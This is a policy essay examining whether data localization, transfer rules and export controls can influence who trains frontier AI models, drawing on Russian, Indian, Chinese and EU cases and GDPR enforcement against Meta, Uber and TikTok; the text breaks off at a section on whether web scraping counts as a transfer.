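# Can controls on cross-border data flows shape who trains frontier AI models?

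## What goes into a frontier model and how a border rule could reach it

A cross-border data flow is any movement of data from one country's jurisdiction to another's. The term also covers remote access, where someone abroad reads data that stays on its server. Governments have restricted such flows for decades to protect privacy, to keep records within reach of their own courts and police, or to help domestic industry. Because AI models learn from data, some governments and some of their advisers now think these restrictions might also let a state influence who trains frontier models, which are the models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

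A restriction meaningfully shapes who trains frontier models if it changes which developers reach the frontier, how far behind the others trail, what developers pay to get there, or where they do the training. A law that changes none of these can still be a good privacy law. Some of these effects also matter more than others. A company that already spends billions of dollars on computers can absorb a larger bill for data far more easily than a year's delay.

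### The inputs to training

Training a model takes computing power (known as compute), data, algorithms and people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) treats the first three as the technical inputs and skilled staff as the input that brings them together. Compute comes from thousands of specialised chips running in parallel for weeks or months. Algorithms are the code that specifies the model's structure and how it learns. Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and whoever holds that file can run or modify the model.

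Most developers disclose little about their data. The introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that even companies that publish their models' weights usually keep the make-up of the training data private. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is an exception and documents the whole sequence for six models.

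In pre-training, the first stage, the largest K2-Horizon model was trained to predict the next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. The team then continued in the same way on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with more long documents and more records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

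The team began post-training by building five specialist versions of the model, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It trained each one in a reinforcement-learning environment, which is a simulated workplace or task with an automatic grader. For example, the model might act in a software sandbox or interact with a simulated user. A program scores the outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Finally, the team merged the specialists into one model and trained it on demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps.

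These stages differ greatly in size. In the *Olmo 3* (2025) project, which also publishes its data, training the base model took over 90% of the compute. The last round of demonstrations for the largest K2-Horizon model came to 330 billion tokens, roughly 2% of its pre-training volume. But post-training turns a text predictor into something that can do a job, and the material for it is much harder to find on the internet.

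### Who holds the data

Public web text is the bulk of pre-training data, and a large part of it comes through Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that copies web pages and lets anyone download the copies. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds over 300 billion pages, probably more than 100 trillion tokens, and grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month. Common Crawl pages made up 76% of the Olmo 3 training mix. Other groups filter the archive and publish the result. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, for example, is a 15-trillion-token corpus drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The American chip company Nvidia also publishes collections that are free to download, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports that they supplied about 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train a Korean model of 314 billion parameters.

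A border rule can do almost nothing to keep public web pages from foreign developers. If anyone abroad can read a page, a foreign crawler can copy it, so publishing the page already sends it across the border. Developers in many countries also hold copies of older pages, which no later law will get back. A state could still block foreign crawlers from new pages on its own sites, and foreign models would then have less information about recent events there. That would make the models less useful for some purposes, but it seems unlikely to keep a serious developer from the frontier.

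Licensed archives have an owner who can refuse to sell. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) lists the picture agencies Shutterstock and Getty Images and the magazine *Time* among the content partners of AI developers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) says it pre-trained its V4 model on freely accessible web data and on proprietary datasets obtained from third parties under signed agreements. It does not name the sellers or say what share of the data was licensed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the licensed data mattered.

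User data means the conversations, documents and clicks that people leave with an online service. Nobody else has a copy unless the users have published them. Privacy law directly regulates these records, but it is less clear whether they matter much for frontier training. DeepSeek says in its documentation that the question-and-answer pairs in its later training came from its own research team, and that a small portion may be based on user input. This is the company's own account, and companies have reasons to play down their use of customers' conversations.

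Expert-made data consists of demonstrations, graded tasks and environments that skilled people build for training. Vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI sell it, and laboratories also make their own. The best of it is not in any public archive, and sellers deal directly with buyers, which helps to explain the American proposal to bar such sales to Chinese laboratories. A laboratory without access to a vendor can still generate training data itself. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes a large pipeline for generating agent data and training in both real and synthetic environments. The K2-Horizon team has published the software it used to produce its mid- and post-training data, so that others can regenerate the data.

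Synthetic data is training data that a model writes or rewrites. Anyone with a capable model can produce it in any country, so it need not cross a border. The K2-Horizon corpus contains about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training alone.

### Sixty terabytes

Suppose a government did want to stop a whole pre-training corpus from leaving the country. How large an object would its officers be looking for? Take 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb and close to the 15.5 trillion behind Kimi K2, and allow four bytes of text per token:

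15 × 10¹² tokens × 4 bytes per token = 60 × 10¹² bytes = 60 terabytes

Four bytes per token is a fair average. The Motif team ran four other developers' tokenizers on sample texts and got 4.5 to 4.7 bytes per token for English and 3.6 to 3.9 for computer code. FineWeb takes up only 44 terabytes on disk, presumably because it is compressed.

Sixty terabytes fit on three 20-terabyte hard drives, or on two of the largest drives Seagate now ships, which hold 44 terabytes each. Corpora have grown since FineWeb, but the pre-training corpus in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which exceeds 32 trillion tokens, or about 128 terabytes by the same calculation, would still fit on three of the Seagate drives. The data can also be sent over a network. A 10-gigabit line, which is not unusual for a company, moves 60 terabytes in a little over thirteen hours. Images and video take up far more room than text, so a corpus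 with a lot of film would be harder to move, but the transfer would still be far from conspicuous.

Data can sit on an unpowered hard drive, but the computers that train a frontier model need a lot of power and space. Sastry and colleagues describe a cluster with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each machine holds eight chips and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 2,500 machines draw about 25 megawatts, before counting networking, storage and cooling. A cluster of that class uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households. The data centers that house such machines can cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a power allocation. These figures are from 2024, and the largest sites have grown since. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that because this infrastructure is so large and expensive, international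 governance can concentrate on five to ten companies.

Even compute is not always visible. An operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite photographs don't show which models a data centre runs. Developers might also spread a training run over many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats detecting such runs as an unsolved problem and leaves open whether they can keep up with the frontier. So far these runs are small. The company Pluralis let the public join the training of an 8-billion-parameter model over the open internet in May and June 2026, and *Agora* (2026) puts the training compute at 3.08 × 10²² operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, needed about 10²⁵ operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), some 300 times as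 much.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) identifies a more serious gap for anyone who wants to enforce a data rule. Inspectors can tell from compute that training took place, but not what data was used, even if they find the cluster.

### Where a border rule can act

Before a developer trains a model on data, someone collects the data, stores it and sends or sells a copy to a recipient, who cleans it and may pass it on. Border rules act at different points along this path, depending on whether they are data localization requirements, transfer rules or export controls.

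Data localization laws require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. Only some of these laws also forbid sending copies abroad, and that difference is crucial for AI training. If a bank keeps one copy of its records at home and lawfully sends another to a foreign affiliate, the data is as available for training elsewhere as it was before. If the law forbids sending copies abroad, a foreign developer who wants to use the data has to train on it inside the country, which can change where training happens without changing who does it.

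A transfer rule forbids sending data abroad or sets conditions on doing so, usually based on the type of data, the recipient or the destination. For example, a hospital might need a regulator's approval, or a particular contract with the foreign laboratory that receives its scans. A well-drafted rule also treats remote access from abroad as a transfer, since an engineer who can read a dataset can often copy it. After a lawful transfer, control depends largely on the recipient's promises, which are slow to enforce in another country.

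A government imposes export controls by listing the goods, software or technology it regards as sensitive and requiring a licence to supply them to certain countries or companies. Export controls overlap with transfer rules, and a single law can do both jobs, but export controls usually reach beyond the first transfer. A licence can depend on who the final user is, and the controls can still apply after an item has left the country, so that the first buyer needs permission to resell it. This makes them the natural tool for controlling intermediaries, such as the subsidiaries, brokers and cloud companies that stand between a source and a final user. However, they were developed for physical goods, which customs officers can inspect.

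All of these rules restrict what leaves a country, and they bind only people and companies within the state's reach. A developer that already holds the data abroad can ignore most of them. None of the three covers the training run, which is the one step that is hard to hide.

### Four questions to put to any control

Sastry and colleagues make their case for compute in two steps, which can also be tried on data. First, they argue that compute matters because systems trained with more of it have reliably been more capable. Second, they argue that governments can control it because of four properties. Large clusters are detectable. Chips are excludable, since whoever possesses one can prevent others from using it. Compute is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up their speed. The supply chain is concentrated, with the Taiwanese company TSMC making most of the advanced chips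 on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. They rate the other inputs and the finished model on the same four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

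Data scores poorly here, which is fair for web text. Once someone has published a file, anyone who downloads it can make further copies at almost no cost, which Sastry and colleagues call the "copy problem". But a single data column groups together very different kinds of data. An unpublished archive with one owner is about as concentrated as a supply can be, and the owner can refuse to share it.

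Some researchers doubt that compute is the better place to intervene. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that rules for the largest training runs leave loopholes because smaller models with good data can match larger ones. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts diminishing returns to scale and suggests that regulators may turn to data and algorithms if they can no longer rely on limiting compute.

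Hausenloy and colleagues make the fullest case for using data as a lever. They argue that developers need more data as they scale up, and estimates suggest that the supply of suitable public text will run out between 2026 and 2032. Scarcity would then give governments natural points of control. Hausenloy and colleagues slightly overstate the pace by saying that data needs grow in line with compute. The 2022 scaling study they cite, by Hoffmann and colleagues, found that data should grow with roughly the square root of compute, so ten times the compute calls for about three times the data.

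They also acknowledge difficulties. One party's use of data doesn't stop others from using it, people are hard to exclude once the data is online, and copying costs nothing. Attackers can plant harmful material in a dataset. Data is also easy to hide, for example on hard drives. Synthetic data worries them most, because developers can generate it covertly and bypass the supply chain. When they wrote, they did not think it was a viable alternative to human text, but the 10 trillion synthetic tokens in K2-Horizon suggest that this view soon became outdated. In a follow-up, *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy extend the concern to compute governance.

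Their paper describes fifteen mechanisms. Ten have some precedent:

- limits on who may fine-tune a model
- restricted access to dangerous datasets
- watermarks in model outputs
- attribution of sources by web scrapers
- audits of the documents that a model consults when it answers
- classification of safe data by volunteers
- automatic filters on inputs and outputs
- heavier weighting of beneficial material in training
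- extension of privacy law to AI-generated data
- technical proof of which data went into a model

The other five are their own recommendations. Data producers would plant "canary tokens", unique strings that reveal unauthorised use. Developers would have to filter out harmful content, report their datasets to an auditor and protect them as they protect model weights. Vendors would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, for transactions above a set threshold.

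Most of this concerns what a model learns rather than who may train one, and none of it is a border rule. The customer checks are the most relevant part, because a ban on selling data to certain foreign developers could hardly work if vendors didn't know who their buyers were.

Taken together, the two papers suggest four questions for any control on data:

1. Is the data necessary for reaching the frontier?
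2. Can its holder withhold it?
3. Can anyone detect a transfer?
4. Is there a substitute?

The question of necessity matches the first step in the argument for compute, and it is easy to skip because data can be sensitive without being useful for training. The power to withhold combines excludability with concentration, since a single owner can refuse to sell but a group of forty will probably include someone who sells. Detection also draws on quantifiability, because officials can apply a volume threshold only if they can measure the volume. Even then, a count of bytes is a poor guide to value, since a few gigabytes of expert work may be worth more to a developer than another terabyte of web pages. The question about substitutes comes mostly from what Hausenloy and colleagues concede about synthetic data, but it applies equally to data from a rival vendor in another country or from a laboratory's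 own staff.

A control is most likely to work when the data is necessary and has no substitute, few parties hold it, and transfers leave traces. A control that meets only some of these conditions can still have an effect. If a substitute takes a year to build, the control causes a delay. If the substitute costs twice as much, the control acts as a tax. A rule can also have an effect when violations are hard to detect, because large companies with lawyers, auditors and disgruntled former employees often comply with laws they could break without being caught. However, Sastry and colleagues note that rules excluding people from information may hold back the law-abiding without deterring others.

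## Data localization in Russia and India

Russia has required companies to store its citizens' personal data on servers inside the country since 2015, and India has required payment companies to do the same with their records since 2018. Both governments have punished large foreign companies that disobeyed. These cases show when companies comply with a localization rule, and they help test the hope that storing data domestically will help domestic AI developers.

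### Russia's personal data law

President Vladimir Putin signed Federal Law 242-FZ in July 2014. The government presented it as a way to give citizens more control over their data and as a security measure during the crisis in Ukraine, according to *New Russian Law Will Require Personal Data of Russian Citizens*, a client note from the law firm Cooley. The legislature first set the start date as 1 September 2016, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and later moved it up to 1 September 2015.

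Morgan Lewis' *Data Localization Laws* explains that the law required anyone who collected Russians' personal data to use Russian databases for the initial recording and storage. Because the requirement covered only this initial step, a company could put the data on a Russian server and then send a copy abroad. The law firm Denuo reports that companies often used Russian databases only as a formal step before moving the data to foreign ones. The law therefore did little in its first ten years to keep the data away from foreign developers.

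In 2016 Russia enforced its data localization law against LinkedIn, though many people had thought the law unenforceable, according to *Russia Turns the Switch off on LinkedIn* (Suvorova, 2016). The regulator, Roskomnadzor, accused LinkedIn of keeping Russian users' data abroad and of collecting data from non-users without their consent. A Moscow court agreed on 4 August, in a hearing that LinkedIn's representatives did not attend, according to *Moscow court upholds ruling to block LinkedIn in Russia* (Hogan Lovells). The city court upheld the decision on 10 November, and a week later Roskomnadzor ordered telecommunications companies to block the site. *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia* (Elterman) describes this as apparently the first major test of the law. LinkedIn lost access to more than six million registered users, according to *Russia starts blocking LinkedIn website after court ruling*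 (Tsvetkova and Osborn, 2016). It still refused to move its databases, and Russia kept the block in place.

The threat seems to have worked better on companies with more to lose. Roskomnadzor said Google, Uber, eBay and Booking.com had already taken the necessary steps, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia to block access to LinkedIn following court ruling on user data*. But this was the regulator's own claim, and a Moscow court fined Google in 2021 for failing to store Russian users' data in the country. Suvorova also found observers who thought Roskomnadzor had singled out LinkedIn to improve its bargaining position with bigger companies.

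At the end of 2019 Russia added fines of 1 to 6 million roubles for a first offence and up to 18 million for a repeat. In February 2020 a court fined Facebook and Twitter 4 million roubles each, about $63,000. Neither company moved its data, and in August 2021 Russia fined Facebook 15 million roubles and Twitter 17 million. These sums are trivial for such companies and far smaller than the fines European regulators have imposed for unlawful transfers. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia blocked both services for reasons unrelated to localization, and so lost its remaining means of pressuring them.

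Russia's localization rule became stricter on 1 July 2025. According to B1's *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (2025), the old text required companies to use Russian databases when collecting data, while the new text forbids them to use foreign ones. Exceptions remain for international agreements, court proceedings, state bodies and journalism. The new text also drops the reference to "operators", so it probably binds contractors who process data on someone else's behalf.

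Lawyers disagreed about whether a company may still keep a second copy abroad. B1 called this uncertain because there was no official interpretation, while BST Consulting warned in *Personal data localization* that the ban might cover even a foreign database that is not the master copy. On that strict reading, Russian law would for the first time keep the data from foreign developers, rather than only require a copy in Russia.

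### India's payment data order

India's central bank issued a rule that was narrower than Russia's but stricter. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), issued on 6 April, required every payment system operator to store its full transaction data "only in India". The bank said it wanted unfettered access to the records for supervision. Companies had six months to comply, until 15 October to report that they had done so, and until the end of the year to submit an audit by a government-approved auditor.

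The word "only" in the Indian rule restricts copies abroad, which the Russian law allowed. In answers to companies' questions, the Reserve Bank of India explained that they could process payments abroad but had to delete the data there within a set time. They could keep a foreign copy only for cross-border transactions, and they needed the Reserve Bank's approval to share the data with an overseas regulator.

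Some of the largest card networks missed the deadline by years. On 23 April 2021 the Reserve Bank of India barred American Express and Diners Club from signing up new domestic customers starting 1 May, as NDTV's *RBI restricts American Express, Diners Club from enrolling new customers* reported. In July it did the same to Mastercard, effective on the 22nd, after what it called "considerable time and adequate opportunities" (Reserve Bank of India, 2021). Existing cards kept working, and none of these orders included a fine.

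All three companies then complied. *RBI lifts the business restrictions imposed on Diners Club International Ltd* (2021) ended Diners Club's ban on 9 November 2021, a little over six months after it began. The Reserve Bank of India lifted Mastercard's restrictions on 16 June 2022, after almost eleven months. The Reserve Bank of India (2022) cleared American Express on 24 August 2022, nearly sixteen months after its ban began and almost four years after the original deadline.

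The Indian order succeeded where the Russian fines had failed because card networks cannot operate in India without the Reserve Bank's authorisation. The Reserve Bank also supervises the local banks that issue the networks' cards, so a network could hardly have ignored the ban in secret. Roskomnadzor had comparable power only when it was willing to block a whole service, which also hurt Russian users. Even with its power over authorisation, the Reserve Bank needed more than four years to get all three companies to comply, and an AI developer could train several generations of models in that time.

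India's general privacy law is much looser. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (November 2025) contain two provisions on transfers. Rule 15 lets companies send personal data abroad, subject to any requirements the Indian government may set about making the data available to a foreign state or bodies it controls. On its face, this condition is aimed at foreign governments and would not cover a private AI laboratory in California.

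Rule 13(4) could have a greater effect because it lets the government, on a committee's advice, specify personal data that "significant data fiduciaries" must not transfer out of India. These are organisations that the government singles out for extra duties, for example because they hold a lot of sensitive data. A broad list of such data could keep a great deal of Indian user data out of foreign training runs. But both provisions start in May 2027, eighteen months after publication. In *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet*, Dhumal found in September 2026 that the government had not published a list of restricted countries either, but that companies were rewriting their contracts anyway.

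### Did the data produce local developers?

Neither Russia nor India had a developer at the frontier in late 2026, though both have serious developers of less capable models. In Russia, the bank Sber released a GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters in November 2025, and the search company Yandex trains the YandexGPT family. In India, the start-up Sarvam AI presented two models in February 2026 that it had trained from scratch, with 30 and 105 billion parameters.

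Some of their earlier models started from foreign weights. Yandex initialised the larger version of YandexGPT 5 with the weights of Qwen, an open Chinese model, and Sarvam built a 24-billion-parameter model on one from the French company Mistral. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, so it almost certainly had enough Russian text. Starting from Qwen saved it the compute that the Chinese team had already used.

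A lack of compute probably held both countries back the most. American and European export controls have cut Russia off from legal supplies of advanced chips since 2022, and many of its engineers left the country that year. India could buy chips but had less money to spend on them. By the end of 2025, the government's IndiaAI Mission had gathered about 38,000 chips for start-ups, universities and public agencies to share. That is slightly less than two of the 20,000-chip clusters that Sastry and colleagues used as an example in 2024.

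Sarvam has a data problem because the web holds little text in most Indian languages. Storing card payment records in India does not solve it, because a list of amounts, times and account numbers teaches a general model very little about language, science or programming. Payment records can still be useful for some AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* describes how South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy models that contained personal information unlawfully sent to China.

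Another, simpler reason localization did not create local champions is that the rules determine where a company stores its data, but the company still decides who may use it. Moving Mastercard's Indian records from the United States to a data centre in Mumbai does not make them any more available to a start-up in Bengaluru. A government that wants its own developers to benefit has to give them access to the data.

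### Police video and Chinese face recognition

China's government has given facial-recognition companies access to police data, and the results are the best evidence that access to data can decide who builds AI. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studied these companies. When a Chinese police department hires one, the company gains access to video from street cameras and sometimes to labelled photographs. It can train an algorithm on this material and then adapt the algorithm for shops or other private customers. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

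A government contract brings a company money, reputation and political connections as well as data, so Beraja and colleagues compared companies that had all won police contracts but probably received different amounts of data. They identified 7,837 facial-recognition companies and matched them to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They called a company's first police contract "data-rich" if the local area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median at the time, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. Of the companies whose first government contract came from the police, 387 began with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one.

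They then estimated this equation:

yᵢₜ = Σ β₁ₜ Tᵢₜ Dataᵢ + Σ β₂ₜ Tᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the total number of commercial software products that company i had registered by half-year t. The variables Tᵢₜ mark how many half-years the company was before or after its first contract, and the sums run over these half-years. Dataᵢ is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 for a data-scarce one. The term γᵢ controls for fixed differences between companies, αₜ controls for changes that affected the whole industry, and εᵢₜ is the error. The coefficients β₁ₜ measure the extra output that followed a data-rich contract.

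A year after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.0 more commercial products than the others. After three years the gap was 1.9 products (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9), or 20.2% of what they had made before the contract. They also made an extra 2.9 government software products, an increase of 51.9%, so the police work had not crowded out the commercial work.

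Companies with data-rich contracts started out older than the other group, had more capital ($35.3 million against $19.9 million on average) and had already produced more software. However, their output had not been growing any faster before the contract, and the estimates barely changed when Beraja and colleagues controlled for these differences. The result also held when they counted only major releases or only video software, which needs the most data. They also found that learning to manage large datasets explained little of the effect.

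I would be more concerned about the measurements.

Camera density is only a proxy for the data a company received, which outsiders could not observe. The classifier that sorted products into commercial and government software had a median accuracy of 72%, and counting products does not measure their quality. Still, Bombardini (2021), discussing an earlier version in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, credited this paper and a companion study with being the first to show that government purchases of AI software spill over into commercial development.

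The finding may not carry over to general models. Beraja and colleagues show that, in theory, extra government data could have no effect if private data is a good enough substitute. Street video of millions of faces had no close substitute, and it was almost exactly the data the product needed. A general model learns from text that developers everywhere can download, and it needs far more compute than a face-recognition system. The study also compared Chinese companies with more and less data, so it doesn't show what would have happened to a foreign company shut out altogether. It does suggest that a state can influence who leads in a specialised field if it holds the essential data and gives it to chosen companies.

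### Trade agreements that forbid localization

Some governments have promised not to adopt rules like these. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has the strictest terms of the three models compared in *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026). Its Article 19.11 forbids the parties to restrict cross-border transfers of information, including personal data, that a company makes in the course of its business. Article 19.12 forbids them to require local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. The Russian and Indian rules got their force from that requirement, but neither country is a party to the agreement.

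Financial data falls under a separate USMCA article, which bans localization only as long as regulators have immediate and complete access to records held abroad. India's central bank said it issued its order because it needed such access, so the order might have been defensible even under this treaty.

A government that restricts transfers under the USMCA can cite a public policy objective, but it must show that the measure is necessary, no more restrictive than needed, and free of arbitrary discrimination. Rangel and colleagues, who oppose such clauses, note that governments relying on similar language at the World Trade Organization (WTO) failed in 46 of 48 attempts. Those disputes were about trade in general, so the figure is only a rough guide to how a data case would go. The agreement between the European Union and New Zealand also bans localization, but it exempts privacy rules from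 the necessity test. The 2021 agreement of the South American bloc Mercosur has no such test either.

The United States has since become less willing to bind itself to such rules. In 2023 it withdrew support for putting the USMCA language into a WTO agreement on electronic commerce. Its recent deals with Malaysia and Cambodia oblige those countries, but not the United States, to let data flow across borders.

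*Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes using trade policy to obtain training data. It assumes that leading developers have already used most public data and now need proprietary collections. American trade negotiators would persuade friendly governments to license important datasets for AI training, and new trade agreements would provide for data sharing. Where possible, these arrangements would be exclusive, to deny the data to China.

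This would address the weakness of localization, because the data would reach developers. An ordinary free-flow clause lets a company move data it already holds, but does not require a foreign hospital or ministry to license anything. Exclusivity would be harder to secure, because an ally would want compensation for turning other buyers away and its officials would have to police every institution that held a copy.

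The proposal emphasizes fine-tuning models for specific tasks, such as drug development and industrial operations, more than advancing frontier models. This fits the Chinese evidence. An exclusive licence to a national health archive might well decide who builds the best diagnostic system, but a frontier developer that lost the bidding could use other data.

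## The European Union's limits on sending personal data abroad

Companies may send personal data out of the European Union only under the conditions in Chapter V of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which together with the EU form the European Economic Area (EEA). Chapter V lets a company store its European records anywhere if it can show that they stay protected there, whereas India's payment data order requires companies to keep data in India.

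Personal data means any information about an identifiable person. Physics textbooks and most computer code contain almost none, but a web corpus is full of names, biographies and forum posts that a developer cannot reliably remove. In principle, the GDPR therefore covers much pre-training data. Whether Chapter V, which governs transfers abroad, also applies depends on how the data crossed the border.

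### How Chapter V works

A company that wants to send personal data out of the EEA first checks whether the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision for the destination. An adequacy decision is a finding that a country, or a sector within it, offers protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. If there is one, the company can send the data without further safeguards. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have such decisions, but China does not.

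For other destinations, the company needs one of the safeguards in Article 46. Most companies use standard contractual clauses, a template from the Commission in which the recipient promises to protect the data. The alternatives include binding corporate rules for transfers within a group of companies, codes of conduct and certification (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

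A contract cannot bind the recipient's government, so the sender must also assess whether the destination's laws would let the recipient keep its promises, especially when intelligence agencies ask for the data. If those laws would not, the sender has to add protection or keep the data in Europe. A common protection is to encrypt the data and keep the keys in Europe. This works for backups, but it is little use for training a model abroad, because ordinary training requires readable text.

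According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the Irish High Court held in June 2026 that a company making such an assessment must be able to demonstrate that the data is protected, not just satisfy itself that it is. A regulator that finds a gap in the assessment can rule against the company without studying the foreign law itself.

Article 49 provides exceptions, known as derogations, for cases where no safeguard is available. For example, a travel agent can send a customer's name to a hotel in a country without an adequacy decision because the booking requires it. People can also explicitly consent to a transfer after the company has warned them of the risks. A company can invoke its own compelling interests only for occasional transfers that concern a limited number of people. None of these exceptions suits a training corpus containing text from millions of people who have no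 relationship with the developer.

### Transfers to the United States

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has struck down two arrangements for sending data to the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are. Both cases began with complaints about Facebook by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. The Court annulled Safe Harbor in 2015 (*Schrems I*) and its replacement, the Privacy Shield, in 2020 (*Schrems II*), because American surveillance fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts. In the second case, the Court left the standard clauses in force but required companies to assess the destination country's law before using them.

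The Commission approved a third arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. American companies join by publicly committing to a set of privacy principles, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Europeans who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to a new body, the Data Protection Review Court. Duball reports more than 3,700 participants in November 2026.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (Allioui, 2025) notes that he also sits on the board of France's privacy regulator but sued in a personal capacity. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. He appealed on 31 October,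 and the Court of Justice had not ruled by mid-November 2026.

Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, had already called the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove an FTC commissioner without cause. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems chairs, points out in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the Commission's decision relies on the independent FTC 259 times. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, urged the Commission to review the framework. In November, EU and US officials said that the FTC could still hold companies to their commitments.

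They may be right about the practice, but EU treaty law requires independent oversight, so the objection looks serious. If the Court of Justice annulled the framework, companies would fall back on standard clauses, as they did between 2020 and 2023, though the clauses turned out not to be enough for Meta.

### Three large fines

In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Meta €1.2 billion, about three and a half days of the company's revenue that year. The DPC supervises many of the big technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. It found that Meta had breached Article 46(1) by continuing to send Europeans' data to the United States after *Schrems II*, as The Conservative's *TikTok Fined €530 Million in Ireland Over Data Transfers to China* reports, and gave Meta five months to suspend its transfers. Two months after the fine, the European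 Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework, and Meta continued the transfers using the framework as its new legal basis.

In August 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to its American headquarters for more than two years without a valid safeguard. The data included locations, payment details, identity documents and sometimes criminal and medical information. Uber had stopped using standard clauses in 2021. It ended the breach in late 2023 by adopting the new framework, so it too kept sending data to the United States under a different legal basis. Uber said it would appeal the fine.

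TikTok had no such option, because its transfers went to China. In May 2025 the DPC fined it €530 million, with €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to tell users about them, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*. Staff in China could remotely read European data stored on servers outside China, and the DPC treated this access as a transfer. It found that TikTok had not shown that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. The DPC ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers and bring its processing into line with the law, with both orders taking effect after six months.

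During the inquiry, TikTok said that it stored no European data in China. In April 2025 it told the DPC that it had found a limited amount there. The company says it has since removed this data, according to The Brussels Times' *TikTok gets European privacy fine of €530 million*. The DPC opened a second inquiry in July 2025 and inspected TikTok's offices, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. The DPC had full legal powers and had spent years on the case, yet it learned where the data was from TikTok itself, which suggests that such storage is hard for regulators to detect.

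TikTok had already added China to its European privacy policy in December 2022, and it disguised identities in some data under Project Clover. But it did not have to cut off its Chinese staff's access to European data. It told the Irish courts that doing so would cost billions, and the High Court suspended the order in November 2025. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026 that transfers could continue during the appeal, RTÉ reported.

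In June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings against TikTok but cancelled the DPC's orders and sent the question back to the regulator. The DPC had refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why Project Clover made no difference. Stanciuc (2026) concluded in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* that TikTok could keep moving European data to China in the meantime. Halpin reported in *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* that, according to the DPC's chair, TikTok would have the right to appeal any new sanctions.

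The fine was also unsettled in mid-July 2026, when the Irish court had yet to decide TikTok's appeal and expected guidance from the Court of Justice, as Newman (2026) reported in *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*. Delays like this are normal in Ireland, where a court must confirm a privacy fine before the company has to pay. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines for breaches of all kinds and collected barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent.

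### Is web scraping a transfer?

None of these three cases was about training a model. It is unclear whether Chapter V even applies to a developer abroad that scrapes European websites, because the GDPR does not define "transfer".

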